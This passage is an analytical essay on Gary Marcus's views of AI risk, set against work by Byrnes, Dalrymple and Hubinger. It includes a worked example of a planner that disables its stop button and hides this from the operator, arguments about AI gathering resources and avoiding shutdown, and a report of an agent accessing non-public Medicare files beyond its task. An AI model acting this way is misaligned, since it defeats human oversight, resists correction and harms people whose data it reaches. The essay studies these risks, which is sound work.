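Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless make a serious case for explicit models. They want to replace tests, which can miss failures, with guarantees like those engineers give for aircraft. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

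Their scheme has three parts. A world model predicts what each output of the AI would do to the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification, or at least puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. If experts can read the world model, they can find a false assumption before anyone gets hurt.

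The proof's reliability depends on the model's accuracy. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a verifier has proved a plan safe over n steps, then the chance that the plan really is safe is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is only about 37% for an error rate of one in a thousand, but 99.9% for one in a million.

How much of a world model people can inspect depends on where it comes from. Marketplace (2025) reports that Marcus wants people to program in some of the rules of the world, which should make those rules readable. According to Brown University (2026), LeCun wants systems to learn from video, audio and other data, and a model learned that way could be as opaque as an LLM. People are the hardest thing to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write an accurate and readable model of human behavior, which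 would itself amount to an AGI. They suggest allowing for a range of things a person might do and proving the plan safe for all of them.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network and whose reasoning people can read in full. It solved 13% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. That is impressive for such a simple program, but the result doesn't show whether the reasoning would stay readable in a system that could run a company.

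A system can write down its model of a game while people still can't see much of what else it is doing. GPT-6 Astra has symbolic world models, yet it seemed to Marcus less monitorable than earlier systems. It also seemed to him more alignable, though he wasn't sure why.

The scheme also gives no special advantage to neurosymbolic AI. Dalrymple and colleagues allow any design for the AI at the center, even one that is impossible to interpret, as long as the verifier can check what it does. That AI could be an LLM. So the scheme is a reason to build verifiers around powerful AI of any kind, but only a weak reason to expect Marcus's kind to be safe.

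### Predicting an objection and ignoring it

Byrnes's reply to LeCun shows that a world model doesn't determine a system's goals. LeCun has proposed a design in which a system predicts the results of its actions and plans accordingly. Its goals depend on a separate part, the Intrinsic Cost module, which reduces the situation to one number for the system's "discomfort". The system tries to keep that number low over the long run.

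Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, points out that LeCun barely says what should go into this module, though he suggests hunger, pain and curiosity, among other things. But a robot that dislikes a low battery, and predicts that people might not recharge it, has a reason to take control of the charger. Dropping those three drives wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI that wants to design a better solar cell also has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

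In his paper, LeCun also suggests making the system feel good when nearby people are happy. Byrnes imagines doing this by having people score video clips for joy, praise and pain, then training a neural network to copy their scores. An AI could then score highly by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin while they thanked it. Byrnes admits he is guessing at what LeCun has in mind, but argues that any such network will make mistakes in situations unlike its training examples, and that a capable planner will seek out the situations that score best.

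Here is a simpler case. A planner runs a factory, and its world model correctly predicts how many units each plan will produce and how likely the operator is to object. It scores a plan as

units produced − w × probability of an objection,

where w is the weight it gives to objections.

| Plan | Units | Chance of an objection | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run normally | 100 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
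| Disable the stop button | 120 | 99% | 120 | 70.5 |
| Disable it and hide the fact | 118 | 1% | 118 | 117.5 |

With w at zero, the planner disables the button. It predicts that the operator will almost certainly object, and a more accurate prediction wouldn't change its choice. With w at 50, it disables the button and hides the fact, because the operator can't object to something he doesn't know about. With w above 1,800, it runs normally until it finds a better way to hide, which a better world model would help it do.

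An engineer could fix this case with a rule that the planner must never touch the stop button, and a verifier might be able to prove that it never will. Explicit systems work best with limits like this, which people can state exactly. "Don't harm anyone" is much harder to state exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

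Byrnes does see one advantage in designs like LeCun's. The world model is separate from the part that judges plans, and engineers know where each one is, even if they can't interpret the numbers inside. This gives them more places to intervene. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to LeCun's design that might deal with Byrnes's objections. In a comment on Byrnes's post, a reader suggested translating the world model's contents into text and limiting how much its upper levels could change in any five-year period, so that people could keep up. A company would find that limit hard to accept if its rivals' systems learned every day.

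### If the successor is cheap

In June 2026 Marcus warned investors in the Financial Times that rivals needing fewer expensive chips could displace today's top models. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reports that he ended the article by saying some form of AI might be worth the money going into data centers if it were reliable, efficient and compatible with human safety. Marcus is right to list these conditions separately, since an efficient system needn't be safe.

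Marcus gives some evidence for the efficiency in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, where he describes a Tufts University experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack from one place to another in the right order. A robot with a neural network and a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, while the best robot model related to LLMs managed 34%. On a four-block version that it hadn't seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and its rivals always failed. The hybrid also used almost 100 times less energy. But the researchers had built it for this kind of task, as Marcus says, so the saving may not carry over to a general system.

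If it does carry over, many more groups could build one. Case and Danger welcome this for their own program, which costs $0.000035 per puzzle and which anyone can download, because they don't want a few people to control AI. Byrnes worries that tens of thousands of groups would be able to train a superintelligence. Governments would gain little from monitoring every giant data center, since the dangerous work could happen elsewhere.

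The data centers would still matter. According to Ma, companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on them and other infrastructure in 2026. Marcus worries that the chips will lose their value. But if someone finds an algorithm that does far more with each chip, the same data centers could run a huge number of copies of it, and a crash in AI shares would make the chips cheaper to rent.

Marcus and Byrnes therefore want opposite things from the people looking for that algorithm. Marcus would rather society spend its next trillion dollars on hybrid approaches than on LLMs. Byrnes hopes researchers trying to copy the brain's algorithm will keep failing until someone knows how to make the result safe. He has noticed that people working on alternatives to LLMs often say their work contributes to safety, and he thinks most of them are sincere.

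## What Marcus himself fears from AI

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus publicly backed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had begun to worry about AI. When some people wondered whether he had changed his mind about language models, Marcus replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that he hadn't. He still thought LLMs had little to do with AGI, and he didn't expect machines to start rapidly improving themselves any time soon. His immediate worry was what he called mediocre AI, meaning unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and that have access to the outside world.

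### How a mediocre system does harm

Marcus argued that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that power often comes down to access, since an idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one task out of a thousand. Someone who gives it three tasks a day will go most of a year, on average, between serious mistakes, and may well conclude that it is reliable. But if 100 million people each give it one task a day, it makes 100,000 serious mistakes a day. As long as it only answers questions, a person can still catch a mistake before acting on it. Once developers connect it to email, payments and other software, it acts on its own answers, and the damage may be done before anyone looks. The harm can grow in these ways even if the model's error rate stays the same. When Marcus wrote, a startup called Adept had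 just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool.

Marcus also feared what criminals would do with these systems. He cited a report in which Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned that LLMs would make online fraud faster, more convincing and far larger in scale. The unreliability of LLMs gives little protection, because a fraudster who sends a million emails can succeed even if most of them are bad.

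Later in 2023, in an essay called *p(doom)*, Marcus distinguished extinction from catastrophe, which he defined as an incident that kills at least 1% of the population. By his figures, that would be about ten times as deadly as Covid. In one scenario, criminals bet against the stock market and then use AI to shut down the American power grid and internet. The United States wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict escalates into war. That June, he had described a similar scenario that ended in nuclear war to the news agency AFP, in an interview that Briefly ran as *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*.

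The scenario needs several unlikely things to happen in a row, and Marcus didn't estimate the odds of any of them. But none of them requires AGI, and a single credible scenario of this kind is enough to refute the claim that only AGI could do catastrophic harm.

### "Phony comforts"

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton published an essay accusing AI skeptics, and Marcus in particular, of offering "phony comforts". Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He was angry about the portrait but agreed with Newton that society should prepare now for much more dangerous AI. He wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from LLMs, but added, "I wouldn't bet the entire species on it." He argued that even a 5% chance that he was wrong would be reason enough to start preparing.

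Marcus also gave a reason to act early that applies even if he is right about scaling. He argued that progress might slow for five years but not forever, and that the world would need a treaty, which tends to take a decade. So if AGI is ten years away, negotiations should begin now.

Newton conceded that Marcus doesn't quite say AI is fake, but thought his arguments were very useful to people who do. Marcus compared this to saying that Taylor Swift doesn't endorse murder but that some murderers probably like her music. Marcus isn't to blame for a conclusion he rejects, but Newton was right that some people draw it, including the ones Alexander answered in 2026.

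### From "not 0%" to 3%

Marcus signed the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published in March 2023. The signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That week he also posted a figure of 1% on Twitter, but he explained in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that this was only a thought experiment. He had no idea how likely disaster was, except that the chance wasn't zero. In the AFP interview, which The Star published as *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), he said the existential threat might be "overblown" for now.

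People in the field call the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to calculate it, and that some people count only extinction while others include lesser disasters. Marcus used it to mean extinction, which he found hard to imagine because people are resourceful and live all over the planet. But he didn't put much weight on his own failure to imagine it, pointing out that plenty of people had been unable to imagine airplanes or nuclear weapons.

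In May 2025, Marcus said on the podcast *Doom Debates* that catastrophe was likely but that extinction still seemed vanishingly unlikely to him. Two months later, he put his p(doom) at "maybe 3%" in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*.

Elon Musk had changed Marcus's mind. At the launch of Grok 4, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Grok was producing antisemitic and violent text, and xAI seemed to Marcus to be fixing it by trial and error. Musk also hoped to build tens of billions of robots, and the Defense Department had begun using Grok. Marcus feared that someone with that much power and so little caution could unleash a system he didn't control.

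Marcus's estimate of the danger had risen sharply, but his opinion of LLMs hadn't improved. In the same essay, he wrote that Grok was a long way from AGI and hardly smart enough to plan world domination.

The new figure fits awkwardly with his older view that catastrophe deserves more worry than extinction. A 3% chance of losing all eight billion people means 240 million expected deaths. A disaster that only just met his definition of catastrophe would kill about 80 million, so even if it were certain, it would cause a third as many expected deaths. He could reply that many catastrophes would be far larger, or that they are easier to prevent. The 3% is also loosely defined, because the essay starts with literal extinction and ends with AI causing "significant harm to the world", which is a much lower bar.

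### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, having previously spent more than two years at OpenAI. He wrote online that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that followed, as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

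Marcus (2026) responded that night in *Two dire warnings*. He thought Coxon was wrong about the timing and said too little about current harms, but he found the account of how people think inside the two companies plausible and disturbing. Coxon then told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years, and Marcus (2026) published a longer reply, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

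In it he defended Coxon against people spreading falsehoods about his career. He accepted that many people at these companies have such fears, and was appalled that they had found reasons to keep building the technology anyway. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had just confirmed as much. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

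Marcus didn't accept that these people know what will happen. He argued that they are experts in AI but show no sign of understanding war or how hard it would be to kill every human being. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, or will any time soon. He also doesn't believe they are superintelligent yet, though he presumes they eventually will be. Even if machines were superintelligent and trying to take over, he argued, someone would still have to explain how that would kill everyone. The best attempt he has seen is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he found it weak and unconvincing.

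That is reasonable to ask of anyone who predicts extinction by 2030. But if it is used to argue that extinction won't happen, it looks a lot like the reasoning Marcus warned against in 2023, when he wrote that his inability to think of a compelling scenario didn't mean there wasn't one.

It also doesn't address a takeover that leaves many people alive, which could still be a permanent disaster. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of a takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reports in *'Sock puppets'*.

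| Date | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Marcus | Maybe a 3% chance of doom, with no deadline |
| September 2026 | Marcus | AI won't kill everyone by 2030 |
| September 2026 | Hubinger | More than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade |
| November 2026 | Christiano | A high risk of an AI takeover within three years |

Christiano is furthest from Marcus because he expects trouble soonest. Marcus and Hubinger may be closer than their estimates suggest. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, and Hubinger may well think most of the danger comes later. Marcus gave his 3% estimate more than a year ago and may have changed it since, but both 3% and 10% are higher chances of a crash than anyone would accept when boarding an airplane.

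Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, thinks numbers like these are worthless. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he compares them to a late-night conversation in a college dorm. Marcus had answered this kind of objection in 2023, arguing that being unable to estimate a risk well doesn't make anyone safe from it, and that even a rough figure helps people decide how much to give up to reduce it.

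### Present harms against future ones

Besides disputing Coxon's forecast, Marcus thinks a decade of talk about extinction has made the AI companies richer and more powerful. He writes that venture capitalists put in billions more every time someone warns that AI will kill everyone. He adds that none of the safety research that worried people have paid for has produced a working solution to the core problem.

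Musk's career gives this some support. He warned in 2014 that building AI was "summoning the demon", then helped found OpenAI and later xAI. But Marcus offers no evidence about why investors invested, and they had a more ordinary reason to do so, since customers pay for the products. Marcus also names the 2023 pause letter, which he signed, among the publicity successes of the "Doomers". The warnings could still be true even if they do enrich the companies.

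Others go further and say that AI's current harms should take priority over speculation about the future. In 2021, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that the AI to fear was already here. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten with a joking summary of the argument: people say AI might be dangerous in the future, but it is dangerous now, so it can't be dangerous in the future.

Marcus mostly agrees with Alexander about this. He wrote in March 2023 that the choice wasn't "either/or" and that criticizing people for worrying about the wrong risk helped nobody. He pointed out that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but that doctors should still work on it.

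Marcus's best argument for starting with present harms is that they and the risks from future AI are both problems of control. Companies can't reliably control the AI they have now, and future systems might be even harder to control. Someone who works on controlling today's agents is therefore also preparing for later ones, and can find out fairly quickly whether a method works. This depends on later systems being similar enough for the lessons to carry over, which Byrnes doubts.

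### The autumn of 2026

By the end of September, Marcus could point to many harms AI was already causing. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), he relayed an Axios report that agents from OpenAI and other companies had been involved in at least tens of thousands of security incidents. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, and he asked about the rest. In early October he warned on television that AI would cost lives, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

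Later that month, there was a wave of hacks that some people called "Black October". In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) added them to a list of harms that already included fake pornography, phishing, disinformation and surveillance. He thought one could easily argue that generative AI had so far done society more harm than good, but acknowledged that its effects on jobs had been milder than some people expected.

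### One breach, two explanations

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia got into parts of a Medicare statistics portal that the government says were not public. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it reached both public and non-public files. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compares OpenAI's account with the government's. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking in September. Neither side has found any sign that the agent reached patients' records.

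In *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (2026), Marcus says that so-called rogue AI is "really just bad software". On this view, a company released a product that it hadn't properly tested or contained, and the agent had no more intention of breaking in than a car with bad brakes has of hitting someone. Such incidents should then become rare once companies contain their products better, and the remedy is to make them do so.

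Someone who shares Hubinger's worries would see this as an early failure of alignment. Developers train agents to finish tasks, and this one may have treated the boundary of the public website as one more obstacle. On this view, better barriers will help for a while, but more capable agents will find more ways around them. The remedy is to learn how to train agents that respect a limit even when they could get past it, and to hold back more capable agents until someone has learned how.

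A simple formula shows where the two views differ:

expected incidents = N × q × r,

where N is the number of tasks, q is the chance that an agent comes across an opening it shouldn't use, and r is the chance that it uses the opening anyway. Suppose agents carry out ten million tasks, with q at one in a thousand and r at one in a hundred. That gives 100 incidents. Better fences that cut q by a factor of ten bring the number down to 10. But if the next model is good enough to find ten times as many openings, the number goes back up to 100, unless its developers have also reduced r.

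Investigators could check whether the agent understood that the files were off limits by asking the model about the same situation outside any task. If it doesn't see the problem, that supports Marcus's view that these systems lack understanding. If it answers correctly but still accesses the files when it has a job to finish, a better grasp of the world won't be enough to stop it.

The breach also exposes a gap in the argument about mediocre AI. Marcus's idiot already has the nuclear codes, and Adept's customers would have chosen to connect a model to their software. But by the government's account, the Medicare agent got access to the non-public files without anyone granting it, and a more capable agent could presumably get more. If so, intelligence matters more than Marcus's slogan about power suggests.

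"Just bad software" also sounds more reassuring than it should. An engineer can usually trace an ordinary bug to a line of code and fix it, but Marcus himself said of Grok that a few small changes could have huge effects nobody had predicted.

### What he wants governments to do

Marcus's main demand in the autumn of 2026 was a temporary recall of general-purpose agents. In support, he cited a warning from David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI, that a loss of control could do much more harm than a nuclear meltdown and that the industry's safeguards were far weaker than those of a nuclear plant. A recall makes sense whether the Medicare breach came from bad software or from a failure of alignment. If bad software was the cause, the recall could end within months. But nobody knows how long it would take to fix alignment, and a recall for that reason would start to look like the pause Marcus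 endorsed in 2023.

He has also proposed several permanent measures. According to GeekWire, he told a Seattle audience in 2024 that risky new kinds of AI should need approval before release, much as drugs do. In an August 2026 PBS interview with Brangham and Norris (2026), he called for safety requirements that keep up with best practice, such as good sandboxes (closed environments that keep an agent off the internet), and for criminal liability when companies ignore them and cause harm. A month later, on the day technology executives met President Trump, he said industry self-regulation was not enough, according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

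Marcus (2026) argues in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* that liability won't work without suitable rules. He is answering some people on the political right who want liability instead of regulation. One practical difficulty is that victims can't sue over a breach they don't know about, and in the Medicare case Australia didn't hear from OpenAI for 84 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes further delays inside the Australian government.

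These measures would do more about the dangers that worry Marcus most than about those that worry Hubinger and Byrnes. Approval before release comes too late if a system can escape while its developers are still testing it, and courts could not act after an extinction. If Byrnes is right about how few chips a superintelligence needs, regulators might not know whom to inspect. A treaty could cover development as well as sales, and Marcus has been asking for one since at least 2024.
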